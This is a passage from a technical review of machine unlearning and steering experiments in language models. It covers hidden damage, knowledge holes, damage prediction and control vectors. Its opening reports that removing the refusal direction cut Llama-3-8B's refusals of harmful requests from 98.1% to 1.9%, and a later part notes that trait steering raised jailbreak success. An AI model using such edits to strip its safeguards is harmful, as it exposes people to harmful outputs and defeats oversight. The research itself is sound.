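Dang and colleagues also tried a version that removes the concept direction from activations on forget texts. Removing the refusal direction cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B refused from 98.1% to 1.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 98.1%. The edit could be presented as a safety measure, yet it removed a safeguard. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by almost nine points. Dang and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so some of the answers not counted as refusals may have been incoherent.

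The concept vector itself had side effects. In Dang and colleagues' results, the vector for turning present tense into past lowered Zephyr's score on capitals from 24.6% to 2.1%, although they say that the task vectors left unrelated tasks unaffected. The random vector lowered the score to 11.2%, which accounts for only part of the drop.

The random vector also did harm. The figure for Mistral-7B in the table is 6.1% because the model gave neither label in 93.2% of cases, not because it mistook good reviews for bad ones. In another test of Mistral with a random vector, on negative reviews, only 0.5% of answers were invalid. Both models scored about 25% on WMDP, though MMLU accuracy was 51.3% in the model with mostly invalid answers and 55.9% in the other. WMDP scoring cannot detect this sort of failure because it takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the answer,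 regardless of what the model would write.

Experimenters should therefore treat the vector as part of the intervention. A run with one random vector cannot separate the effects of forgetting from those of that particular vector, so they need to draw several vectors and test the model's traits with each. Dang and colleagues recommend documenting and reviewing the target concept, the forget set and the retain set before deployment. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and do not claim that every concept can be controlled this way.

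### Training against the forgotten text

Gradient ascent and related methods target the model's outputs instead of its activations. Scholten and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget that John Doe is a carpenter. Training lowers the probability of "carpenter" after a question about John Doe's job, but may also lower the word's probability in other contexts.

One study used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method, to make a model forget a tenth of TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. It then measured the probability the model gave to words from the forget set where they appeared in 100 Wikitext passages, and compared this with the probability given by a model trained only on the retain set. NPO lowered the probability by 0.12 on average. A considerable number of words went from near certainty to almost zero, even though the passages had nothing to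 do with the invented authors.

They also turned 84 of the TOFU questions into multiple-choice ones, with the correct answers reworded. After NPO, the correct answer was often the least likely option. A model that had never learned the answers would score close to chance, so an accuracy well below 25% is a sign of suppression, although the standard measurement would count it as excellent forgetting.

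Scholten and colleagues propose an alternative called partial model collapse, which never trains on the original answer as a target. The model answers each forget question several times. The procedure then picks one of the answers at random, favouring those unlike the model's original answer, and trains the model to give the chosen answer more often. If $r(x_i)$ is the dissimilarity of answer $x_i$ from the original, between 0 and 1, the chance of picking it is

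$$P(x_i) = \frac{e^{r(x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j)/\tau}}$$

where a small $\tau$ makes the choice stricter. A separate term trains on retained questions as usual.

A simplified case shows why the original answer disappears. Suppose the model gives the original answer 90% of the time and a different one 10% of the time. Each round draws two answers and keeps a different one if there is one. If training then matches the chosen answers perfectly, the share $p$ of different answers follows $p_{t+1} = 1 - (1 - p_t)^2$ and rises from 10% to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% over five rounds. If the model never gave a different answer at the start, training would change nothing. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge this limit but did not run into it in practice.

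On the Wikitext passages, partial collapse changed word probabilities by about zero on average, with little spread. It also balanced forgetting and retained accuracy better than the older methods on three models of up to 12 billion parameters, after the researchers had tried 100 settings for each method. The forgetting scores call for some caution because the researchers measured forgetting by the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and they rewarded the method for low overlap with the model's original answer, which is nearly the same measure when that answer was correct.

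The model often replaced the forgotten answers with made-up ones or gibberish, and sometimes with statements that no information was available. A made-up answer about a real person could do more harm than the true one, and none of the scores would measure that harm. A different reward could discourage such answers, but Scholten and colleagues leave that to future work. They also note that the model's early samples may contain the private information, so the method does not completely avoid training on it.

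### Removing knowledge or suppressing its expression

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. The difference matters because people can often recover suppressed knowledge. A dissociation test is one way to distinguish the two. After an edit stops the model from using some knowledge in one way, researchers check whether the model can still use it in another.

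*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) suppressed a single French-specific SAE feature in Gemma 3, then tested whether the model could still produce, understand and translate French, and measured its general reasoning on MMLU. The model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its MMLU performance remained intact. If the edit had removed the model's knowledge of French, comprehension would have failed too.

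An earlier paper, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), instead interpreted similar results as the loss of a specific language capability. It removed the two features most specific to a given language and measured how well the model predicted text. Predictions got much worse in that language and changed far less in others. But predicting the next word of a French text tests production, so a model that could still read French and had only become less likely to write it would do just as badly.

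The French result does not show that every edit of SAE features is shallow. The researchers suppressed only one feature, and comprehension may rely on others. Some of the knowledge may also lie outside the features, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that editing a sparse autoencoder's features cannot change what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Comprehension and production may also be easier to separate for a language than for a fact. Many people can read a language they can't write, but it is less clear what it would mean to understand an answer without being able to give it.

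SAE edits have also had mixed results at removing hazardous knowledge. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy made two small Gemma models fail WMDP biology questions with minimal side effects by editing individual features. Setting a feature to zero did not work, so they had to set it to a negative value. Editing several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports that the edits work much better when a classifier applies them only to inputs that resemble the forget set. That may well reduce the side effects, but because the method leaves the weights unchanged, it can only suppress the knowledge, not remove it.

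Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. Li and colleagues argued that CUT does more than mask knowledge because a simple classifier trained on the unlearned model's activations could pick the right WMDP answers only slightly more often than chance. But CUT trains the model to displace those same activations, and it changes the weights of just three layers. Anything the other layers store about the subject remains, even if the model can no longer use it. Dang and colleagues concede that their versions may only mask the knowledge.

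The same doubt applies to losses outside the forget set. A 20-point drop on infectious disease questions could mean that unlearning removed the knowledge, or that medical words now trigger the scrambled activations meant for bioweapons. Experimenters could check by also testing whether the model can judge or translate a passage on the subject. If it does well, the damage is in how the model answers questions, and a better retain set may be enough to prevent it.

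## Finding and predicting damage that fixed benchmarks miss

A fixed benchmark covers a tiny part of what a language model knows, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that unlearning did no damage. Suppose unlearning ruins a model's answers on a topic that makes up one in every thousand questions people ask. A benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random from what people ask would have a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of containing no question on that topic. If it contained one, the score would fall by 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice. Real benchmarks cover subjects that someone chose, not a random sample, so a damaged topic can be missing however many questions there are.

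Researchers have tried to catch damage that fixed benchmarks miss by searching for questions the unlearned model fails on, predicting damage from the data before unlearning starts, and comparing the model's internal features before and after unlearning.

### Searching for knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a well-formed question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. Questions that the forget set helps to answer don't count, because unlearning is meant to make the model fail on them.

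In one of the two methods for generating questions, a language model picked keywords from the texts to be forgotten and wrote harmless "adjacent" questions about those keywords. From a text on making a pipe bomb, for example, it produced questions about pipes in plumbing and potassium nitrate in agriculture.

Another language model, Llama-2-7B, is trained to write "latent" questions, which are meant to make the unlearned model fail. This generator starts from adjacent questions and from questions based on the retain set. It writes a new question, the unlearned model answers, and a judge model sets the reward. For a valid question, the reward is 10 if the answer is gibberish and up to 9 if it is readable, with higher rewards for worse answers. An invalid question gets 0. A bonus for variety makes the generator less likely to repeat one successful question.

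Ko and colleagues kept only the questions with the maximum score of 10. They then removed invalid questions, questions that overlapped with the forget set, and near-duplicates. For the unlearning method RMU, this left 75 of 1,627 questions.

They tested RMU on a Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned hazardous biology, and three other methods on Mistral-7B models that had unlearned 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons. LLMU combines gradient ascent, ordinary training on the retain set, and training to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. NPOGD combines negative preference optimisation with ordinary training on the retain set. A failure in the table is an answer that GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score, 1 out of 10.

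| Method | Adjacent failures, before → after | Latent failures, before → after | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0% → 38.5% | 0.3% → 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 0% → 75.2% | 0.6% → 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 0% → 31.7% | 1.0% → 82.3% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 0% → 45.7% | 0% → 98.7% | 7.26 → 6.96 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

MMLU barely detected these failures. MT-Bench did better, and its 1.6-point drop for LLMU was large enough to cause concern. The clearest example of hidden damage came when Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU but updated all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. The MT-Bench score then averaged 6.62, close to the original 6.70, but the model failed on 21% to 24% of adjacent questions and 58% to 61% of latent ones, depending on which of three judges scored the answers. The damage varied widely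 between training runs. Scores on adjacent questions averaged 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

Many of the failed responses did not answer the question at all. The GAKL model kept repeating the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the RMU model wrote nonsense when asked how virology relates to other sciences. LLMU's answers were more often readable but irrelevant.

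The latent questions for RMU were mostly about viruses, vaccines and public health, which are not far from the forget set. For the other three methods, they ranged over cooking, history, folklore and entertainment, so the damage reached subjects with no obvious link to drugs or weapons.

### Why the failures give no damage rate

RMU's 98.7% failure rate was measured on 75 questions that Ko and colleagues had kept because the model had already failed them. The figure mostly confirms that the failures recur when the model answers again. It gives almost no information about how often a user would encounter one.

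In a paper on attacks that try to make AI systems misbehave, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, and that researchers have to define that quantity by specifying a distribution over prompts. For damage in ordinary use, the quantity would be

$$P_{q \,\sim\, \text{ordinary use}}\left(\text{original model answers } q \text{ well, unlearned model fails}\right)$$

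An adversarial search draws its questions from a different distribution, which the generator's training deliberately shifts towards failure.

Suppose one unlearned model fails on 1 in 20 ordinary questions and another on 1 in 2,000. A search that tries 40,000 ordinary questions on each and keeps every failure will collect about 2,000 questions for the first model and 20 for the second. Both collections have a failure rate of 100%, although the first model fails a hundred times as often. The number of attempts per failure would distinguish the models here, but even that measure is unreliable when a trained generator writes the questions, because the generator gets better at finding failures during the search.

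The adjacent questions are more informative because nobody selected them for failing. RMU's 45.7% estimates the rate for harmless questions built from keywords in the forget set, with a margin of error of about 10 points for 105 questions. Users presumably ask such questions much less often than other kinds. A developer could estimate the rate for ordinary use by giving both models a random sample of real user requests. If the developer found no damage in 1,000 requests, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%.

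A search is still a good way to disprove a claim that unlearning did no damage, since one reproducible failure is enough. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because the generator may have covered the wrong subjects.

Testing each finding on new prompts also guards against selection effects. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, give the original and changed models the same prompts and have a language model describe how their answers differ. A second language model uses the description to judge whether the original or the changed model wrote an answer to a new prompt. The researchers keep a description only if it significantly improves these judgments after a correction for multiple testing.

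Pope and colleagues applied this method to a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions based on prompts about personality and values held up. About 10 of the 50 descriptions based on prompts that mostly ask the model to complete a text about a person or other entity did. The unlearned model left more blanks, made more factual errors and gave vaguer answers. These differences were mild. Given one answer from each model, the second language model would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Pope and colleagues caution that their method is based on typical answers and may miss rare failures, which an adversarial search is designed to find.

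### Two repairs

An obvious repair is to train the unlearned model on the questions it fails. Ko and colleagues tried two versions of this on the LLMU model, ordinary training on the questions and training to match the original model's predictions. They then searched for failures again.

| Model | Harmful answers on the forget set | Adjacent failures | Failures on latent questions used in the repair | Failures on newly found latent questions |
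|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, no repair | 0% | 38.5% | – | 89.4% |
| Ordinary training | 10% | 0% | 10.6% | 65.5% |
| Matching the original model | 90% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |

Matching the original model fixed every question used in the repair but undid most of the unlearning, bringing back harmful answers to 90% of the forget set. Ordinary training kept more of the unlearning but left more failures.

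The other repair repeats the unlearning on the original model with a better retain set. Ko and colleagues filled most of the retain set with questions that the previous round had exposed, 600 latent and 100 adjacent. The model still stopped giving harmful answers, but it scored very low on 62% of the 600 latent questions, down from 90%, even though the training was supposed to protect them.

After each of three such rounds, a new search produced latent questions with failure rates of 87%, 95% and 92%. Ko and colleagues conclude that repairing some holes opens others. Selection accounts for part of these high rates, so we can't tell from them whether the total number of holes rose or fell. Failures do seem to have remained easy to find, because the rate dropped to 15% after the repair that matched the original model. The failure rate on adjacent questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2%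 and 27.6%. Some of that movement may be chance, because separate LLMU runs differed so much.

### PreUnlearn: predicting damage from the texts

Ko and colleagues suggest predicting, before unlearning, which harmless knowledge it might damage. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) attempts this by comparing the forget set with texts containing knowledge the model should keep.

They first needed damage to predict. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten domains by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B then unlearned every set separately with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. That makes 600 unlearned models. For each one, they measured how much perplexity rose on three layers of text:

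- **L1, intended loss:** the forget set itself.
- **L2, same-domain damage:** other passages from the same domain.
- **L3, distant damage:** passages from the other nine domains.

With gradient ascent on Llama, average perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on L1, 3.8 times on L2 and 2.4 times on L3. Perplexity rose most on L1 and least on L3 for every model and method, but the size of the increases varied widely. On Qwen, gradient ascent multiplied L1 perplexity by almost 13. NPO and UNDIAL multiplied it by only 1.05 to 1.65 across both models, though at the lower end of that range the model had hardly forgotten anything.

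Perplexity can also make the damage look worse than it is. Su and colleagues tested the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent on multiple-choice questions they wrote about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set (L1), 3.6 on same-domain passages (L2) and 2.9 on distant ones (L3). The drops shrink with distance from the forget set, as expected, but those on L2 and L3 differ little. The models still answered 52% of the forget-set questions correctly, down from 61%.

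The quantity that PreUnlearn predicts is the share of the forgetting that leaks to other text. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$,

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means no damage on the evaluation set, and 1 means as much damage as on the forget set. The average figures for Llama with gradient ascent give a $\rho$ of roughly 0.81 for L2 and 0.54 for L3. Because $\rho$ is relative to the damage on the forget set, the same value can correspond to very different amounts of absolute damage. When $\rho$ is 0.5, a 5% rise in perplexity on the forget set corresponds to a 2.5% rise on the evaluation set, while a 13-fold rise corresponds to a 3.6-fold rise.

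For each pair of sets, Su and colleagues compute 80 features. Some describe a single set, such as its passage length, how varied its vocabulary is and how similar its passages are to each other. Others compare the two sets, such as the distance between their centres after a small separate model turns each passage into a vector. These features come almost entirely from the text, whereas Ong and colleagues' forecast for steering relies on the activations of the model being steered.

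Su and colleagues then trained ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees to predict $\rho$. They trained on nine of the ten domains, using cross-validation that left out one of the nine at a time, and also tested on the tenth. The table shows the share of variance explained ($R^2$).

| Model | Unlearning method | Best regression in cross-validation | Same regression on the tenth domain | Best of the three on the tenth domain |
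|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The fourth column is the fairest guide to what a developer could expect, because a developer must choose a regression before seeing the new domain. The predictions worked well for UNDIAL and explained roughly half the variance for the other two methods. The results in the last two columns come from a single new domain, so another domain could give quite different figures.

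Su and colleagues recommend using the tool to rank risky pairs of sets, but the rank correlations they report are inconsistent. For UNDIAL on Llama, the correlation was 0.59 in one leave-one-domain-out experiment and at least 0.86 in another.

### Why distance matters most

The strongest signal of damage was the distance between the centres of the forget set and the evaluation set, with less damage when they were further apart. Damage tended to be greater when the passages in the forget set were long or very similar to each other. Properties of the evaluation set alone were weaker signals.

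On Llama, using all 80 features instead of only those based on the two centres raised the rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.54 for gradient ascent and from 0.35 to 0.56 for NPO, but barely changed it for UNDIAL (0.60 to 0.59).

A simple mathematical case shows why closeness should matter. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, study gradient ascent on one deleted example $x_f$ in linear regression. They compare the result with a model retrained without that example. For a retained example $x_q$, the extra squared error is approximately

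$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ does not depend on $x_q$. Gradient ascent changes the model only along the direction of $x_f$, so it affects another example only as far as the two overlap. Doubling the overlap quadruples the damage, and an example with no overlap escapes almost entirely. Dolgova and Stich found the same concentration of damage near the forget set in image classifiers.

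Language models are highly nonlinear, but they show a similar pattern when researchers measure closeness in the models' representations. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained examples closer to the forget set degrade more after unlearning. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of the correct answer differed by about 10% between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and the quarter least similar.

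Some damage may be unavoidable. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition under which no small update can achieve the required forgetting without hurting performance on the retain set. The condition applies to one training step at a time and is more likely to hold when the forgetting requirement is stricter. A developer can check it before unlearning starts.

PreUnlearn's predictors must be trained on damage from earlier unlearning. Su and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each combination of model and unlearning method, using 90 forget sets that the model had already unlearned. The method would therefore save little work for someone who wants to unlearn a single topic, but it could save more for a company that handles frequent deletion requests, provided that the predictor stays accurate on requests that differ from clusters of Wikipedia passages. Su and colleagues did not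 test RMU, and they warn that methods that work on activations may behave differently.

### MNEME: comparing the models' features

In *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) look for damage inside the model. Their method, MNEME, needs a model that has already undergone unlearning, so developers can't use it to foresee damage beforehand. The "predicting" in the paper's subtitle means predicting, before anyone runs behavioural tests, which abilities have got worse.

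MNEME is based on a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Both models process the same text, about 200 million tokens from a general collection called the Pile. At a middle layer, an encoder $\Psi$ combines their activations $a^{(b)}$ (before) and $a^{(f)}$ (after) into one sparse list of features $z$, and a separate decoder for each model turns the list back into activations:

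$$z = \text{TopK}\left(\Psi\left([a^{(b)};\, a^{(f)}]\right)\right), \qquad \hat a^{(b)} = z\,D^{(b)}, \qquad \hat a^{(f)} = z\,D^{(f)}$$

TopK keeps only the most active features, about 100 per input out of roughly 100,000. Each feature $j$ has one direction in the original model, $d_j^{(b)}$, and one in the unlearned model, $d_j^{(f)}$. If unlearning has suppressed the feature, its direction in the unlearned model should be shorter. A standard way to compare the lengths is

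$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{(b)} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{(b)} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{(f)} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means the feature has almost disappeared. For example, if the direction for a hypothetical "vaccines" feature shrank from length 2.0 to 0.5, $R_j$ would be 0.8.

Next, Llama-3.1-70B writes a description of each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, and a language model shortens the description to a label of one or two words, such as "religion". The labels of the changed features form a list of subjects that unlearning may have damaged.

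To check such lists, Kassem and colleagues used RMU to unlearn the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from three models, then measured which MMLU subjects had lost accuracy. They did not consult MMLU's subject list while producing the labels. MNEME was 96% accurate on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 98% on Zephyr-7B and 92% on Llama-3-8B. Random picks were 47% accurate, and GPT-4o's guesses about which subjects would decline did far worse than MNEME.

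It is unclear from these figures how many false alarms there were. In another test in the same paper, on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, random guessing had a precision of 100%, meaning that every subject it picked had lost accuracy. That should be possible only if the scoring left out the unaffected subjects. If the WMDP test was scored the same way, a method that flagged every subject would also have 100% precision. In the insecure-code test, MNEME missed 37% of the affected subjects.

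Using MMLU as the answer key also limits the test. The test can show that MNEME finds losses that a fixed benchmark also detects, but MNEME would be most useful for losses the benchmark doesn't cover. Kassem and colleagues provide a little more evidence, reporting that retraining on texts that strongly activated the relevant features partly reversed the side effects. They still describe MNEME's evidence as correlational, since a feature can change without causing any particular failure.

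Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that MNEME will miss small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard crosscoders consistently fail to recover the important features when training has changed a model only narrowly. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct activations using few active features, and features shared by both models help with that far more often than rare differences do. RMU deliberately causes a large disturbance on forget texts, so the changes in the WMDP case may have been easy to detect.

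Their improved version adds a training term that rewards correctly reconstructing the difference between the two models, and reserves 80% of the dictionary for features the models do not share. On ten models with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word, it found features that changed the behaviour when the researchers steered with them. None of the ten had undergone unlearning, so it is still unknown how much the new version would help find damage from unlearning.

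### What each approach needs and misses

| | PreUnlearn | MNEME | Search for knowledge holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it works | Before unlearning | After unlearning, before behavioural tests | After unlearning, as a behavioural test |
| What it needs | The forget set, texts to check, and results from earlier unlearning runs | Internal activations of both models and a large collection of general text | Answers from both models, a judge, and a generator trained for each unlearned model |
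| What it can find | Which of the listed topics are most at risk | Subjects whose internal features have changed | Specific questions that the model now fails |
| What it would miss | Topics nobody listed, and damage unrelated to similarity of text | Small or rare changes, and changes that its feature labels describe badly | Failures far from its starting questions, and readable but false answers |

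The last gap in the search is that it discards questions that produce fluent but wrong answers. Ko and colleagues kept only latent questions that earned the full reward, which the judge gives only for gibberish. Confidently describing a poisonous mushroom as edible would earn less reward than repeating "here", although it would be more dangerous. Changing the reward could fix this, but the judge would then need the right answers.

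The search found the edible-mushroom question without anyone having thought of mushrooms beforehand. PreUnlearn could have flagged it only if someone had included a set of texts on fungi. MNEME would have needed a feature for fungi that had visibly changed, and a label that made the link to food safety clear. However, a developer can't learn from the search how many similar questions remain.

A developer could use the approaches in sequence. PreUnlearn can help the developer choose among forget sets and show where the retain set needs more material. After unlearning, the developer could start a search with questions about the subjects MNEME lists, so that the search depends less on keywords from the forget set. A random sample of real requests would then show how common the damage is.

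Nobody seems to have tested the three approaches against each other, and their accuracy figures measure different things. Ko et al. and Kassem et al. both studied Zephyr-7B after RMU had removed hazardous biology knowledge, so someone could check whether the subjects MNEME flags in that model are the ones where the search found failures.

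## Control vectors: is it the direction or the disturbance?

If a steered model behaves differently from the unsteered model on the same prompts, the edit caused the difference, apart from sampling noise. But the edit moves the activations both towards whatever the vector represents and away from the values that later layers normally receive. If a politeness vector makes a model less accurate, the reason may be that polite answers are vaguer, or that adding any vector of that length would reduce accuracy. Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one can't separate these explanations, because the unsteered model had no vector added.

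A control vector supplies the missing comparison. The experimenter replaces the studied vector $v$ with a control direction $r$ of length one and pushes equally hard:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert v \rVert\, r$$

The layer, tokens, prompts and sampling settings stay the same.

Directional ablation needs a different kind of matching. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so ablating a random direction removes almost nothing. The component along a concept direction may be much larger. A fair control would shift each activation along a random direction by the same distance that the real ablation moved it.

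### Four kinds of control vector

The table lists the controls from least to most strict.

| Control | How to build it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw every coordinate at random, then rescale | Any push of this length would have the same effect |
| Orthogonal | Remove a random vector's overlap with the studied vector, then rescale | The control contains some of the studied direction by accident |
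| Shuffled labels | Use the same examples and the same calculation, but assign the labels at random | Any difference between two groups of these examples would have the same effect |
| Unrelated concept | Use the same calculation on examples of another concept | Any coherent concept vector would have the same effect |

Random vectors are a weak control because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) found that the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B varied more than negligibly in only 59 of 4,096 directions. They used 200 prompts, so they could not have found more than 199, and the true number is probably higher. But if 59 were right, a random vector would have on average only 1.4% of its squared length in those directions, while a difference of means would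 lie almost entirely within them. Later layers may react more strongly to any push in the directions in which activations normally vary, whatever concept it represents.

Orthogonal vectors are hardly better controls than random ones, because a random vector overlaps so little with the studied one that there is almost nothing to remove. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of control for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. Steering along this direction shifted the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B by 9.1 points. They conclude that the direction has a causal role, which requires the controls to shift the rate much less.

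Removing overlap matters more with shuffled labels. Suppose an experimenter flips a coin for each of 50 pairs of examples to decide whether to swap the pair's labels. If 30 pairs keep their labels and 20 swap, the shuffled vector contains $(30 - 20)/50 = 0.2$ of the original vector, plus noise. The shuffled vector is usually shorter than the original because most of the systematic difference cancels, so rescaling it to full length also magnifies the remaining part of the original. Subtracting the overlap before rescaling avoids this.

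The strictest control uses a vector for a real but irrelevant concept, such as bookshelves when the studied vector concerns evaluation awareness. A vector that beats the random controls but not this one probably points in a direction the model is sensitive to, but its effect is not specific to the concept. Even a vector that beats all four controls may owe its effect to something else its examples share, such as length. Ruling out length would require a control built from examples that differ in length but not in the concept.

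### Testing a vector against a set of controls

One control vector is not enough, because controls differ from each other. Suppose the studied vector raises some behaviour by 20 points, and 20 control vectors change it by these invented amounts:

+26, −24, +21, −18, −15, +14, −12, +11, −9, +9, −8, +7, −6, +5, −4, +3, −2, +2, +1, −1

Three of the 20 controls shift the behaviour by at least 20 points in either direction. If the studied vector were no different from a control, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 21 vectors by the size of their effects. The p-value is the share of the 21 with an effect at least as large as the studied vector's, counting the studied vector itself:

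$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls with } |\text{effect}| \ge 20\}}{1 + \#\{\text{controls}\}} = \frac{1 + 3}{1 + 20} = \frac{4}{21} \approx 0.19$$

So a 20-point shift is not unusual for a vector of this length, and the experiment provides little evidence that the concept matters. If the experimenter had predicted an increase beforehand, she could count only the two controls that raised the behaviour by at least 20 points, which would give $3/21 \approx 0.14$.

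Averaging the controls would give the opposite impression. Their 20 shifts have a mean of exactly zero, with a standard error of 2.8 points. A paper could truthfully report that control vectors changed the behaviour by 0 ± 2.8 points on average while the studied vector changed it by 20 points, a difference of about seven standard errors. But the standard error measures how precisely the experimenter knows the average control shift, and the studied vector should be compared with how far a single control typically lands from zero. The standard deviation of the control shifts is 12.7 points, so the studied vector is only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero.

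Large opposite effects also occur in practice. Li and colleagues steered six models towards traits not explicitly tied to refusal, such as openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Depending on the trait and model, the success rate of jailbreak prompts rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. Someone who used these vectors as unrelated-concept controls in a study of refusal and reported only their average effect could easily conclude that unrelated concepts have little effect.

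With $n$ controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For 20 controls that is $1/21$, or about 0.048, even if the studied vector beats all of them. A threshold of 0.005 requires at least 199 controls. Ong and colleagues use the same formula when they test their forecasts against shuffled data, and with 200 shuffles their smallest possible p-value is just under 0.005.

The formula also assumes that the studied vector had no advantage over the controls. If the experimenter tried ten layers and kept the one where the studied vector worked best, she should also pick the best layer for each control.

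### The difference-in-differences test

Researchers can also add a control on the outcome side, by measuring something that the vector should not affect. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, the vectors come from probes trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, false or neither. One of the statements is "The city of Riga is in Latvia", where the truth of the sentence is open until the last word. The difference-in-differences test takes the effect of an intervention on correct tokens, such as "Latvia", and subtracts its effect on random tokens. If $s$ is a token's score before the intervention and $s'$ its score afterwards, then

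$$\text{DiD} = \left(s'_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{correct}}\right) - \left(s'_{\text{random}} - s_{\text{random}}\right)$$

In a hypothetical example, steering towards "true" raises the log-probability of correct tokens by 0.9 and that of random tokens by 0.5. The difference is 0.4, so more than half of the apparent effect is not specific to correct tokens.

The subtraction removes only disturbances that affect both kinds of token equally. Many disturbances flatten the model's predictions, making likely tokens less likely and unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose a meaningless push lowers the probability of "Latvia" from 60% to 30% and raises that of a random token from 0.01% to 0.1%. With natural logarithms, the difference-in-differences is $-0.7 - 2.3 = -3.0$. An experimenter who had tried to push the model towards "false" might take this as strong confirmation, although the push contained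 no information about truth. Control vectors would reveal the problem, because they would also produce large negative values.

### Side effects at each strength, beside a random vector

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) is a good example of how to report controls. Gupta and Gupta studied whether a model follows a document in the prompt when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they built a difference-of-means vector from questions where the model followed the document and questions where it answered from memory, then added the vector at the last token during generation. They tried several strengths and compared the results with those from random vectors of equal length.

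Without steering, the model followed the document on 46.7% of 137 test questions. Steering raised this to 56.9% at strength 20 and 58.4% at strength 30, but it fell to 56.2% at strength 40. With random vectors, it stayed at about 45%.

They also counted the questions that steering helped and hurt. At strength 20, the studied vector helped 10.2% of the 137 questions and hurt none, though with a sample that size the true rate of harm could still be about 2%. At strength 25, it helped 11.7% and hurt 1.5%, while the random control helped 1.5% and hurt 2.9%. The random control therefore changed about six answers, but the changes mostly cancelled in the average.

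To check for general damage, Gupta and Gupta measured how much each strength changed the model's next-token predictions. The KL divergence was 0.076 at strength 20 and 0.170 at strength 30, and they allowed at most 0.1. Scores on two tests of general ability moved by no more than about one standard error. Strength 20 was the largest they tested that passed every check, so the better result at strength 30 came with a larger change in predictions than they had decided to allow.

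Gupta and Gupta found a further problem in their own metric. It measured context-following as a share of the answers that match either the document or the model's memory, but steering can change how many answers match either. Suppose 60 of 100 answers follow the document and 40 follow memory, a share of 60%. If a damaging push leaves 30 that follow the document, 5 that follow memory and 65 that do neither, the share rises to 86%, although half as many answers follow the document. In one case, this kind of bias changed an estimated effect by a factor of four. They therefore fixed the set of questions before steering and divided by all of them.

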